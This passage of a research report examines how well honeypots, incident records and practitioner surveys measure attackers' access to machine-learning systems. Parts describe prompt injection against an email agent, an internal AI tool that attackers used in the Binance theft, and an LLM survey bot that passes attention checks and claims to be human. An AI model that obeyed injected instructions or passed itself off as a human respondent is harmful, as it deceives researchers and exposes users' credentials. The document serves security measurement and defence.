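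These visitors sought query access, preferably access that someone else paid for. This fits the trade in stolen access to language models, and it shows that people do look for the kind of open server that internet scans find. But the 91,000 sessions are not a count of attackers or of separate attacks. If the two addresses belonged to one group, that group produced all but about 11,000 of the sessions.

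Some of the traffic may also have come from people measuring exposure, since test prompts like those that Marr and Censys sent would look much like an attacker's first attempt. Researchers can exclude known scanners from honeypot counts, but they can't always tell who is using an address.

A decoy represents only the type of system it imitates. A decoy that imitates an open Ollama server attracts people who scan the whole internet for easy targets, and they may leave when they find nothing they want. The decoy then records their search but not what they would have done with a real model. This decoy doesn't attract a fraudster who wants to fool a particular bank, a partner's employee with access to training labels, or a competitor copying a commercial model through thousands of accounts. More careful attackers may also recognise a decoy and avoid it. The number of sessions on a decoy therefore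 can't be converted into the share of real systems that attackers have used.

A different sort of decoy could help explain OWASP's missing incidents. Researchers could give an AI agent its own mailbox, publish the address and store fake passwords where the agent can reach them. They could then count every email that attempted prompt injection by telling the agent to send the passwords somewhere, whether or not it worked. The mailbox would still attract fewer targeted attacks than one at a real company with something to steal.

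### The Binance theft

An attacker who takes over an employee's computer can use an AI tool that is closed to outsiders. This happened in October 2026 at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, where hackers stole $6.3 billion. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the attack based on Binance's account. In June, an employee on the exchange's wallet development team downloaded a tool that hackers had tampered with. According to a person familiar with the incident, the hackers had advertised it so that it appeared above the genuine version in search results. Binance replaced the employee's computer and changed the credentials, but by then the hackers had learned who worked on the wallet team and in what roles.

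In September, a second engineer who was looking for work interviewed for a job that did not exist, including a video meeting with the supposed chief executive. The engineer downloaded malicious code as part of the process. On 20 October, the hackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they ran a malicious script from the second developer's computer with credentials stolen from the first. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes and kept withdrawing other currencies for nearly four hours.

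The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The hackers gained an employee's access through fake job interviews and tampered downloads, which are old methods. The AI tool helped them extend that access to people with more power over the wallets.

The Korea Times does not explain how the tool helped. The hackers may have tricked it with an injected instruction, which would be an attack on the model, or simply asked it to do something that the engineer was allowed to ask for. If they simply asked, the model could have worked exactly as intended, and the fault would lie in the permissions that Binance had given the tool. It is then doubtful whether the theft would meet Bieringer and colleagues' definition of an AI security incident, because the AI system's own confidentiality, integrity and availability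 may have remained intact despite the obvious harm.

The case also shows that a record's classification can depend on when it was written. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published within hours of the theft, suggested that an attacker had used an engineer's compromised laptop to get into part of its systems and submit withdrawals. The fuller account, which described the fake interview and the AI tool, followed on 3 November. A database entry written from the first notice and never updated would list an ordinary intrusion with no AI involved.

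## Whom do the surveys reach, and whom do they miss?

Incident records leave out attacks that nobody notices or reports. Researchers can survey people about access before any attack happens, but the results describe only those who answer. Grosse and colleagues reached their 271 practitioners through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups. The answers are good evidence that each kind of access exists somewhere, but the percentages are much weaker evidence about deployed systems in general and could be wrong by more than the stated 6% margin of error.

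### No list to sample from

A sampling frame is the list or channel from which a study draws its cases. A pollster with a complete list of voters can pick names at random and calculate how far the result is likely to be from the truth. Nobody has such a list of machine-learning systems or the people who build them. Companies rarely disclose which systems they run internally, and engineers don't need a licence, so no professional register covers them. Grosse and colleagues could not find a reliable estimate of how many practitioners there are.

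Lists are missing for much smaller groups too. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wanted to survey companies that sell AI security and relied on earlier studies to find them. According to DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market*, desk research in 2025 found 66 such companies, and a study in 2026 counted 111. DSIT attributes the increase to market growth, but a list compiled this way also gets longer when people search more thoroughly.

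Without a sampling frame, researchers can't tell who received an invitation and ignored it. The Polish survey *Generative AI use before medical visits* went out through 15 Instagram accounts, and another 101 shared it. The researchers could not determine how many people had seen it or how much the accounts' audiences overlapped. Surveys posted on LinkedIn and in Slack groups have the same problem.

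The channels also favour people interested in security. One of the Slack groups that Grosse and colleagues used, MLSecOps, is devoted to the security of machine learning. The questionnaire was in English, and many participants took part because the topic interested them. It is hard to say which way this moves the results. People interested in security may lock down their systems more than most engineers do, or they may have become interested because their systems are exposed. Engineers at banks and defence companies, who often can't discuss their work, probably ignored the invitation, and their systems may be among the most closed. Participants who work together could also have described the same system, which an anonymous survey can't detect.

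### How the sample could move the access figures

If a group is too small in the sample, the error depends on how much too small it is and how much its access differs from everyone else's:

error = (group's true share − its share of the sample) × difference in access

In the 2023 survey, 77.1% of the respondents' employers had their headquarters in Europe or North America, and only 2.5%, or about seven, had theirs in East Asia. Among respondents who named a region, about 18% worked for companies based outside Europe and North America. If the share among all the world's practitioners were 50%, and those companies were 20 percentage points more likely to allow outside queries, the survey's figure for query access would be too low by (0.50 − 0.18) × 20, or about 6 points, which equals the margin of error. The 50% and the 20 points are invented, because nobody has measured either number.

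The share of respondents with models in production matters more for a claim about deployed systems. About 140 respondents (51.7%) had models in production, and 94 (34.6%) counted as open to black-box evasion. The share of deployed systems open to this attack could be anywhere from zero, if none of the 94 were among the 140, to 67%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but even a gap of 20 points between deployed and unfinished systems would put the share for deployed systems about 10 points away from the overall 34.6%. The strict test that Grosse and colleagues used for links between stage and access could easily have missed a gap of that size.

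They also told respondents with several projects to describe one, "for example your favorite". A favourite project is perhaps more likely to be a new product with outside users than an old model that forecasts stock levels. Even if respondents had chosen at random, the answers would have over-represented systems with large teams. If nine engineers at a company work on one public chatbot and a tenth looks after nine internal models, nine of the ten engineers would report a system that accepts outside queries, though only one of the ten systems does.

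### What the 6% margin leaves out

The margin of error comes from a standard formula for a share near 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 271) ≈ 0.060

About 95% of random samples of 271 people would give a result within 6 percentage points of the truth. The formula for this margin uses no information about the survey except the number of respondents, so the margin would be the same however they were recruited. Grosse and colleagues note that a margin of 2% would take several thousand participants (at least 2,401 by this formula), but recruiting them through the same channels would leave any bias from those channels in place.

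The 6% is also the wrong margin for rare answers. Applied to the 4.1% of systems open to white-box evasion, it gives a range from −1.9% to 10.1%, and a share can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a share p in a sample of n, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The observed rate is 11/271, or about 4% of systems. Even if the sample had been random, the interval for the true rate would run from about 2.3% to 7.1%.

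Missing answers add more uncertainty. Of the 271 respondents, 68 (25.1%) left at least one of the four main access questions unanswered, while 89 reported that third parties could send queries and see outputs but had no access to the training data or weights. The possible range for this pattern is:

- if none of the 68 had it, 89 ÷ 271 = 32.8%
- if all of them had it, (89 + 68) ÷ 271 = 57.9%

The 43.8% figure for complete answers is correct only if the 68 who skipped a question would have answered like everyone else. They may have skipped it because they didn't know the answer or because their employer would object, and people with either reason could also have unusual access. The range could be narrower, since some of the 68 answered some of the questions and those answers may rule this pattern out, but adding the sampling error of a random sample would widen it to between about 28% and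 64%.

By coincidence, 68 other respondents reported no outside access at all. The same reasoning puts their share between 25.1% and 50.2%.

### A match on age and gender

Grosse and colleagues defend their sample by comparing it with a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. The two samples had similar age and gender distributions and roughly similar levels of education. The gender match was partly deliberate, because the researchers monitored the ratio while recruiting. Team sizes differed, and the respondents' experience with AI was closer to that of Kaggle's American respondents than to that of its respondents worldwide. Kaggle's respondents were also volunteers, so even a perfect match would not prove that either sample represented practitioners in general.

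A match with earlier samples supports the access figures only if the matched characteristics are related to access. Two 30-year-old men with master's degrees can work with very different systems, such as a public translation service and a camera that checks welds in a factory. The sample also resembled earlier ones in company size and progress with AI, but the survey linked neither to access. None of these matches shows that the sample had a typical mix of business models, applications or industries, which may matter more.

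### Panels, quotas, weights and company samples

Grosse and Ebert avoided some of these problems in their survey of chatbot users by screening a paid panel. Because they knew how many people they had screened, they could calculate what share were regular users, which is impossible for a survey spread through Slack. They calculated an error of 2% for the screened sample and 3–4% for the final one, but these figures are also valid only if the people were selected at random. People who answer online surveys for money may well be more comfortable with chatbots than the average adult.

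Practitioners are also much rarer than chatbot users. If one panel member in 100 built machine-learning systems, a team would have to screen about 27,000 people to find 271. Paying participants would give some unqualified people a reason to pretend they qualified.

Quotas set the number of respondents from each group, such as 50 from East Asia. This stops one region from dominating the sample, but all 50 could still be people the researchers already knew.

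Weighting keeps the same respondents and counts those from scarce groups more heavily. It makes the result less precise, which the effective sample size shows:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

Weighting the seven respondents with East Asian employers to count for a quarter of the total would shrink the effective sample from 271 to about 90 and raise the margin of error from 6% to 10%. Researchers also don't know what share of practitioners have East Asian employers, so they can't tell whether a quarter is the right weight.

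Sampling companies is more promising because lists of companies exist. DSIT's *AI Adoption Research* used a commercial database to sample private UK businesses with at least five employees. Interviewers completed 3,500 phone interviews between February and May 2025. They asked for the person responsible for technology and checked that this person knew what the business used. DSIT included extra companies from sectors likely to use AI, then weighted the results by business size and sector to match the population.

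Only 16% of the businesses used AI, so finding 271 that did would take about 1,700 interviews without those extra companies. Finding 271 that build their own systems would take many more, since few developed AI in-house. The person responsible for technology may also not know about "shadow AI", which employees use without approval. But an interviewer could ask how many systems the company runs and pick one at random, which would stop respondents from choosing their favourite projects.

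### Surveys by companies that sell AI security

HiddenLayer (2024), which sells protection for AI models, surveyed 150 leaders in IT security and data science and announced that 77% of companies had identified breaches of their AI in the past year. The respondents' companies had an average of 1,689 AI models in production, which is hardly typical, given how few UK businesses used any AI a year later. HiddenLayer does not explain in the announcement how it found its respondents or what it counted as a breach.

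HiddenLayer's next survey gives some clues about what counts as an "AI breach". HiddenLayer reported that 45% of the 250 IT leaders surveyed had identified breaches from malware in models downloaded from public repositories. Such malware can infect a company's computers without changing how any model behaves, so an "AI breach" in these surveys can be very different from the six attacks in the practitioner survey.

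The same release reports that 74% "definitely" knew of a breach in 2024, up from 67% the year before. The original headline figure for that earlier year was 77%, which presumably included people who were less sure. Measured from 77%, the share would have fallen slightly. Even the rise from 67% to 74% could be chance. If both samples had been random, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 16.

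In the third survey, 31% of organisations did not know whether they had had a breach, though HiddenLayer (2026) describes this as "over a third". So at most 69% knew of one, which is less than the 74% in the previous survey. The press release gives the sample as 250 IT and security leaders, but the web page for the report, HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), mentions more than 500 security professionals. When Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, repeated the 77% figure, it gave the sample as 50 people instead of 150.

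HiddenLayer benefits from high figures because they make its products seem necessary, but that doesn't make its 77% false. HackerOne, which sells security testing for AI, has a similar interest but got a much lower figure. In April 2024, the month after HiddenLayer's announcement, it commissioned an online survey of 300 American IT and security professionals, and a third reported an AI security incident, according to Industry Today's *1/3 of Companies Experienced an AI Security Incident*. Sampling error can't explain a gap of more than 40 points, so the two surveys probably differed in whom they asked or what they counted.

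### Official surveys

The UK government's annual survey of cyber security breaches has a much better sample. For the latest edition, DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), researchers drew businesses at random from a commercial database and interviewed 2,112 of them, mostly by phone, between August and December 2025. Weighting reduced the effective sample to 1,376, and the margin of error is 2.6 percentage points for a result near 50% and 1.6 for one near 10%.

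The results also show how much the choice of companies matters. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26*, a summary for businesses in Northern Ireland, gives the share that reported a breach of any kind:

| Size of business | Reported a breach |
|---|---|
| Micro | 42% |
| Small | 46% |
| Medium | 65% |
| Large | 69% |

Micro businesses make up 81% of UK businesses with employees and small ones 16%, so the overall rate is about 43%. A survey that asked only large businesses the same questions would report a rate 26 points higher. DSIT does not compare these results with the government's breach surveys from 2012 to 2015, partly because those used a self-selecting online sample with more large businesses. The same objection applies to comparisons with HiddenLayer's figures.

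Even with random selection, DSIT acknowledges that businesses can report only the breaches they detected, and that those that have had serious incidents may be less willing to take part. The survey leaves out sole traders and most of the public sector. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* criticises DSIT for presenting uncertainty in an overly complex way.

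The main problem with using these surveys to measure attacker access is their questions, because none of the results below shows whether outsiders can query a company's model or read its weights. The latest survey found that 31% of businesses were using, adopting or considering AI, and that 24% of those had security measures for it, which is about 7% of all businesses. An earlier DSIT survey devoted to AI and security found that 47% of businesses had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks, according to Stedman, of the research firm that ran the survey. DSIT's *AI cyber security survey* lists objectives covering the technology businesses used, their security practices and their plans.

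### Automated respondents

Researchers who recruit online now also have to check whether their respondents are people. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Westwood describes a program that completes surveys by itself. It sends each question to a language model, along with an invented identity and its earlier answers, then enters the reply with realistic pauses, mouse movements and typing errors. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. When told to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if a language model, it always typed 17.

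This shows what such a program can do, but not how many are in use. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the danger. One member of their group, Andrew Gordon, works for the survey company Prolific and led a study of how common automated answers are. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Prolific paid for the study and built the detector. Westwood objected that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the detector.

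An independent study found higher rates. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. On seven online platforms, between 6% (Prolific) and 41% (MTurk) failed. The tests caught every commercial AI agent that had only simple instructions. If they caught all automated respondents and wrongly flagged 2.4% of people online too, then:

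automated share = (share that failed − 0.024) ÷ (1 − 0.024)

This gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. The true shares could be lower, because people at home may look up or paste answers in ways that resemble an agent. They could also be higher if some agents went undetected. The tests never caught one agent, whose designer knew them in advance. However, that agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1.

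Fake answers distort rare results most. Suppose 7.7% of real respondents choose "accessible to 3rd party" on a question with three options, such as the one about access to model weights. If simple bots pick at random, a sample with 4% bots would show 8.7%, and one with 40% bots would show 18%. A language model would not answer at random and might consistently choose "under access control" because that sounds plausible, which would make public weights look rarer than they are.

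Automated answers probably had little effect on the 2023 practitioner survey, because it offered no payment and the commercial agents that Zhang and colleagues tested did not exist yet. Anyone who repeats the survey with a public link will have to take more care. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey that researchers advertised through professional and social media networks in September 2025, expecting about 60 responses. They received 32 in three weeks, and in the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334. The researchers suspected that AI had generated most of them. Personal invitations would keep out most automated respondents, but they would also limit a survey to people its researchers already know how to reach.

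## Do practitioners know and report what outsiders can reach?

Even a random sample of practitioners can give wrong figures, because practitioners may not know what outsiders can reach, may misunderstand the question, or may not want to disclose the answer. They can also report only the past attacks they noticed. Interviews show that such errors happen but not how often, and even a small error rate matters for rare kinds of access. If practitioners wrongly described 4% of closed systems as open, those mistakes could account for almost all of the 4.1% that the 2023 survey found open to white-box evasion.

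### Who in a company knows the answer?

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers about why companies rarely defend their models against attacks. The researchers recruited them through Upwork, a website for freelancers, without mentioning security, so that people interested in the topic would not be more likely to apply. Nearly half of the interviewees did not know about attacks on machine learning, and all but one had never put a defence in place. Clients and managers rarely asked for defences, which take time and money and can make a model less accurate. In most of the companies, no one was responsible for protecting the model.

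If nobody is responsible for protecting a model, there may also be nobody who knows everything outsiders can reach. Several data scientists told Mink and colleagues that they did not know how their data was collected or secured, and a data engineer knew little about the models coworkers built with the data. Some considered their data safe because it was internal, but did not know whether anyone had checked it.

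Each questionnaire in the 2023 survey asked one person about the training data, the weights and the outputs. A data scientist may know who can query the model but have to guess who can change the data. Grosse and colleagues offered "I don't know" as an answer to the questions about public data, but not to the four main questions about access. Respondents who didn't know the answer to one of those four could skip it or guess, and a guess looks the same in the results as an informed answer.

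Even a well-informed respondent may find it hard to give one answer about access to a whole product. Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at European companies with fewer than 200 employees for *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*. Six described several models or separate processes within one project. If the public can query only one of those models, "accessible" and "not accessible" are both partly right.

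### Attacks mistaken for break-ins

Bieringer and colleagues asked their interviewees to draw their systems and mark where an attacker could interfere. Many mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary break-ins. One person at a healthcare company thought that membership inference required logging in to the company's computers, although the attack works through a model's answers. Another said that an attacker poisoning the data would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure, although their company's users were already uploading data.

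Practitioners who picture every attacker as an intruder may overlook the access their company gives its own users. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees, whose company offered its models through a public interface, believed that an attacker could use adversarial examples only after getting deep into the company's internal systems. Another, at a bank, trusted the security team to stop attacks, although clients could query the bank's models without breaking in.

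These mistakes would badly distort a survey that asked people whether their systems were open to evasion. Grosse and colleagues avoided much of the problem by asking about components and working out the possible attacks themselves. The person with the public interface could have correctly reported that outsiders can send queries while believing that evasion was impossible. Asking about components helps less with training data, because the person whose users uploaded data might think only of the company's database and call the training data closed.

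A short explanation may not correct a misunderstanding. Towards the end of each interview, Mink and colleagues defined attacks on machine learning and gave several examples, but some interviewees still misunderstood what an attacker needs until they had discussed it in detail. An online questionnaire can't provide that discussion. In the earlier survey of 139 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues described each attack in two sentences and asked why it was or wasn't relevant. Of the 49 written answers that called evasion less relevant, five seemed to confuse it with another attack, for example by mentioning the quality of the training data, which evasion does not alter.

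Technical terms cause further errors. One of Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library. Most interviewees had heard of poisoning and backdoors, but few knew the term "neural trojans", which means something very similar. Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) explained each attack as well as naming it in their online survey, *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, because people may know an attack by another name or by none. A survey about access could likewise replace "model parameters" with "the file containing the trained model".

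### Does expertise make the answers better?

In their survey, Boenisch and colleagues found relatively low awareness of security and privacy threats. Awareness rose with years of machine-learning experience, but not with level of academic education. This is a reason to ask experienced staff, though people who know a lot about attacks may not know who has permission to open a particular database. Later papers give different sizes for the survey. Grosse and colleagues give 83 participants, while *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* gives 72 and describes them as interviewees.

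*Comparative Insights* (February 2026) compares industry with academia, but its industry side is an online survey of only 12 professionals. The researchers recruited them at a conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. The academic side consisted of students who tried two security exercises, so it adds no answers about deployed systems.

*Comparative Insights* reports that professionals with a background in security were more likely to worry about attacks on machine learning. The two tests of this link gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, while the two for a background in machine learning gave 0.056 and 0.101. But the researchers ran six such tests, and a standard correction for this would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.008, which neither security result would meet. Ten of the 12 people had worked with machine learning, so there were only two without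 that background to compare them with.

The same survey also shows that people may answer general questions about security without first-hand experience. Of the eight participants who had experience with neural networks, four identified security problems in generative adversarial networks, a type of model that produces images and other data, but only one had worked with such a model. At least three of the four must have relied on something they had read or heard. A question about access should therefore ask about a system the respondent works on, and how they know the answer.

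Screening people by their training or self-rated knowledge may not help much. In Bieringer and colleagues' study, the person who thought a poisoner would have to get through Google's cloud had completed a course on attacks against machine learning. Another person, with no security training, correctly explained that an outsider could send the model 100,000 images and build a copy from its answers.

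The 2023 survey found no significant link between knowledge of AI security and reported access. If people without this knowledge often mistook open systems for closed ones, they should have reported less access than the experts. The result is only weak evidence against such mistakes, because the strict test could have missed a link and experts may work on different kinds of systems.

### Silence and unnoticed attacks

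Some companies won't discuss their systems. Two multinationals refused Bieringer and colleagues' request for interviews after assessing the risks internally, so the study covers only small companies. One person declined to take part in Grosse and colleagues' survey of 139 practitioners, citing confidentiality. Nine others looked at the questionnaire and declined because they felt they knew too little, had no experience of the topic or found it irrelevant to their work.

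People who take part can still hide an embarrassing answer. Someone who has left a model open by mistake would presumably choose "not accessible" or skip the question, and either choice lowers the reported share of open systems. Anonymity makes it safer to answer honestly, but it also stops researchers from checking the answer against the system.

Attacks are easier to miss than open access. None of Mink and colleagues' 21 interviewees monitored their models for attacks. Some watched for drops in accuracy, waited for customers to complain, or compared new data with month-old data. These methods may catch poisoning that changes a model's overall performance, but a single adversarial example hardly affects average accuracy. One of Bieringer and colleagues' interviewees was not worried about poisoning through user-uploaded images because the company had not seen much of it.

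People can also mistake an accident for an attack. A respondent in the survey of 139 described a case that resembled poisoning, in which one very common malware family had distorted a model's training. The cause was a badly configured filter. Had nobody found it, the respondent might have reported an attack. A company's answer about whether it has been attacked is therefore reliable only if the company can detect attacks and investigates what it finds.

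### Checks inside a questionnaire

Researchers can find some misunderstandings before a survey starts by asking testers to think aloud as they answer. If a tester reads "third party" and starts talking about a cloud supplier, the researchers know they need to define the term. Grosse and colleagues used testers from their own networks, who may have shared their vocabulary, and this could be why the ambiguous term "test data" stayed in the survey. Testers from other companies and professions would be more likely to misunderstand it.

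Another check is a control question about something that doesn't exist. In the survey of 139 respondents, Grosse and colleagues included a made-up attack in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. The table gives the average relevance rating of each attack, in the order respondents saw them.

| Attack | All 139 | 40 with a course on such attacks | 99 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | 2.37 | 2.88 | 2.17 |
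| Evasion | 1.99 | 2.65 | 1.73 |
| Backdoor | 1.76 | 2.38 | 1.51 |
| Made-up attack | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Membership inference | 1.71 | 2.40 | 1.42 |
| Model stealing | 1.71 | 2.35 | 1.44 |

Respondents rated the made-up attack far below the real ones, although some still found it highly relevant. The two attacks that came after it scored much higher, so tiredness can't explain the low rating. Respondents who had taken a course rated every real attack higher than those who hadn't, but the two groups' ratings of the made-up attack did not differ significantly.

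The averages are hard to interpret because they seem to include people who gave no rating. Respondents could choose from four levels of relevance, "I don't know" or "I don't understand threat scenario". Answers about the made-up attack averaged 0.26 with a standard deviation of 1.85, which is impossible if no answer counts as less than zero. Grosse and colleagues must therefore have given some answers negative values, presumably those without a rating. So the low average could mean that people judged the attack irrelevant or that they didn't understand it. Both reactions are sensible, particularly since the attack's description involves deleting an "untrained" model "after training".

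This control can identify people who call every threat relevant, but it doesn't test whether respondents know their own systems. A survey about access could include a question whose answer researchers can check, such as whether the product has a public website where anyone can try the model. Researchers would need the product's name to check the answer, so the survey could no longer be anonymous.

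Researchers can also drop questions whose answers look like noise, as Grosse and colleagues did with four scales, including one on how likely respondents were to notice an attack. They describe the answers as normally distributed around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75. But a normal distribution with those quartiles would put about 18% of the answers outside the scale, below 0 or above 100. People choosing numbers at random would produce those quartiles, but so would accurate answers about systems that differed this much. Asking the same question twice, some time apart, would help distinguish these explanations. Asking about something concrete, such as whether and how often anyone reviews the model's inputs, might be better still.

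The answers about access were clearly not all random. In the first version of the 2023 survey, 8.5% of those who answered the question about training data said that third parties could access it. About a third of any respondents who picked randomly among the three options would have given this answer, so at most about 25% (3 × 8.5%) can have answered at random. This limit does not cover people who misunderstood the question and chose the same wrong answer.

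### Correcting for wrong answers

If researchers know how often people answer wrongly, they can correct the result. Sensitivity is the share of open systems that respondents correctly report as open. Specificity is the share of closed systems that they correctly report as closed. The reported share then contains both correct and false reports of open systems:

reported share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

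Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The error rates in the table are illustrative because nobody knows either rate for the 2023 survey. The table uses an assumed sensitivity of 80%, meaning that respondents overlook one open system in five.

| Closed systems wrongly called open | True share if 4.1% is reported (white-box evasion) | True share if 34.6% is reported (black-box evasion) |
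|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 43.3% |
| 2% | 2.7% | 41.8% |
| 4% | 0.1% | 40.3% |

The white-box figure depends almost entirely on how often people wrongly call closed systems open. Almost every system is closed, so even a low error rate produces many false reports. With an error rate of 2%, about five of the 11 respondents behind the 4.1% would be mistaken, and with 4%, nearly all of them would be. For black-box evasion, the overlooked open systems matter more, and the true share is higher than the reported one in every row.

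Practitioners could wrongly report a model's weights as either closed or open. A developer may call the weights closed, forgetting that users can copy the model from a phone app. Another may take "accessible to 3rd party" to mean that customers can use the model, and report private weights as open. Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater than their figures suggest, because practitioners can report only the routes they know about. For white-box evasion, however, false reports of open weights could outnumber the missed routes, and the figures would then overstate the threat.

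The correction also increases the sampling error. With a sensitivity of 80% and a 2% rate of false reports, the 95% interval for a random sample changes from 2.3–7.1% to about 0.4–6.5%. Uncertainty about the two error rates would widen the interval further.

Some respondents are also more likely than others to produce a false report. If outsiders can already query a model, one wrong answer about its weights is enough for it to count as open to white-box evasion, whereas a respondent with a completely closed system has to make two mistakes. About 40% of respondents allowed queries, so an overall false-report rate of 2% would require roughly 5% of this group to be wrong about their weights.

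### Testing the answers against the systems

To measure these error rates, researchers would have to survey organisations about their systems and then test those systems with permission. The surveys described here don't include such tests, and internet scans and studies of apps, which do test systems, don't record what the owners believe.

In such a validation study, each company would list its machine-learning systems, and the researchers would pick one at random. A practitioner who works on that system would answer the questions about access. Testers would then try to reach each component, first as strangers and then as ordinary customers. They could send queries, look for the weights in apps and on servers, and trace the training data to see whether outsiders can change it at its source. Comparing the answers with the test results would give the sensitivity and specificity of each question.

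The respondent should answer before learning about the test, since people who expect one may check their system first. Someone else at the company could give permission for the test. The testers would also need to inspect the system's settings from the inside, because failing to get in does not prove that a system is closed. Researchers and companies would have to use the same definition of a third party, or a disagreement over whether customers count as third parties would look like a wrong answer.

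The study would have to be large to reveal much about rare access. If 4% of systems had open weights, 1,000 companies would provide only about 40 such systems. A sensitivity of 80% measured on 40 systems has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. A specificity of 98% measured on the 960 closed systems would have a margin of only about one point, and specificity matters more for the white-box figure.

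Companies that agree to a test may be better organised than those that refuse, and the multinationals that turned down even an interview would probably turn down a test too. The error rates among volunteers could therefore be lower than those among companies in general.

A cheaper option is to ask two people who work on the same system the same questions. Whenever they disagree about who has access, at least one of them is wrong. If each independently had a 2% chance of wrongly calling a closed system open, they would disagree on about 4% of closed systems. But colleagues often share misunderstandings, and two people who both believe that an attacker has to break in would give the same wrong answer.

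## Does rare access make an attack assumption wrong?

Even if researchers knew exactly how often attackers have each kind of access, they could still disagree about what to do with that information. Suppose a validation study confirmed that only 4% of systems were open to white-box evasion. Some researchers would then spend less time on white-box attacks, while others would keep testing every defence against an attacker who has the weights. These positions are compatible if the first group is judging which risks are common and the second is deciding how to test a defence. They conflict when someone has to choose which problem to fund or fix first.

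### The case for studying common access

Grosse and colleagues want researchers to focus on the access that practitioners report. They recommend studying black-box evasion and model-stealing attacks that need fewer than 100 queries, and poisoning and backdoor attacks that alter less than 10% of the training data. They argue that when researchers spend time on attackers with more access than this, common settings go unexamined.

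Gilmer and colleagues add that attackers will choose the easiest method that works. Researchers had designed stickers that make a vision model misread a stop sign, but someone who wants self-driving cars to miss the sign can knock it over. This requires no knowledge of machine learning, and the cars have to cope with fallen signs anyway because wind can blow signs over.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested the best defence at the time for a model that reads handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it while keeping to its limit on how much an attacker could change each pixel. They instead changed only the background, by any amount, so that people could still read the digit, and the defence failed completely. They also drew a line across each image at a random angle, without using the weights, architecture or training data, and typically needed only six queries to find an error.

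*Position* (2025) makes a related complaint about certified defences, which mathematically guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. It argues that research on these guarantees does not match what real systems need and may even harm their security.

### The case for assuming full access

Kerckhoffs's principle, from an 1883 work on military ciphers, is that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Modern cryptographers publish their algorithms and keep only the keys secret. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) applies the principle to machine learning and recommends testing defences against attackers who know everything about the model, including its weights.

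"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" allows a defender to keep a small secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't work it out through queries. Random numbers that the defence draws afresh for each input can meet both conditions. A fixed set of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker can find them by subtracting the expected output from the actual one.

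A model's weights often fail both conditions. To replace them, the owner has to train the model again, and an adversarial example that fooled the old model may also fool the new one. Attackers can also learn a lot about weights through queries, which researchers have used to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models. The weights of a small fraud detector that its owner retrains every week come closer to meeting the first condition.

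Access can also change suddenly, for example when a company moves a model from its own servers into a phone app. Leaks also accumulate. If 3% of private models leaked each year (an invented figure), about 14% would leak within five years, although a survey in any one year would find few recent leaks. Grosse and colleagues partly accept this argument. They call their results a "momentary picture" and write that security assessments "should not rely on changeable configurations", such as the number of queries a company currently allows.

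Full-access tests can also reveal failures that ordinary tests miss. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. The chance of seeing at least one failure in a million random tests is:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

A tester who knows the weights can search for the failure directly. A search that finds nothing is strong evidence that the system won't fail by accident either.

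*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defends full-access testing for language models. It argues that academic research should aim for lasting insight more than immediate protection, and that testing without full access can hide why a defence works. For example, researchers found an attack that worked on several commercial models, and some of them resisted it after an update. Outsiders could not tell whether the companies had made the models more robust or only added a filter.

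Some researchers recommend assuming attackers have less than full access. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrates attacks on seven defences, recommends a realistic threat model in which the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and can send queries. Outsiders would have had less access than this to many of the systems in the 2023 survey, since at least a third of respondents allowed few or no queries.

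### How much does a full-access test prove?

An attacker with the weights can always ignore them, so a defence that stops the best possible full-access attack also stops attackers who know less. But researchers can run only the best attack they have found. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains how such a result relates to the others. If accuracy means the share of attacked inputs that the model still handles correctly, then:

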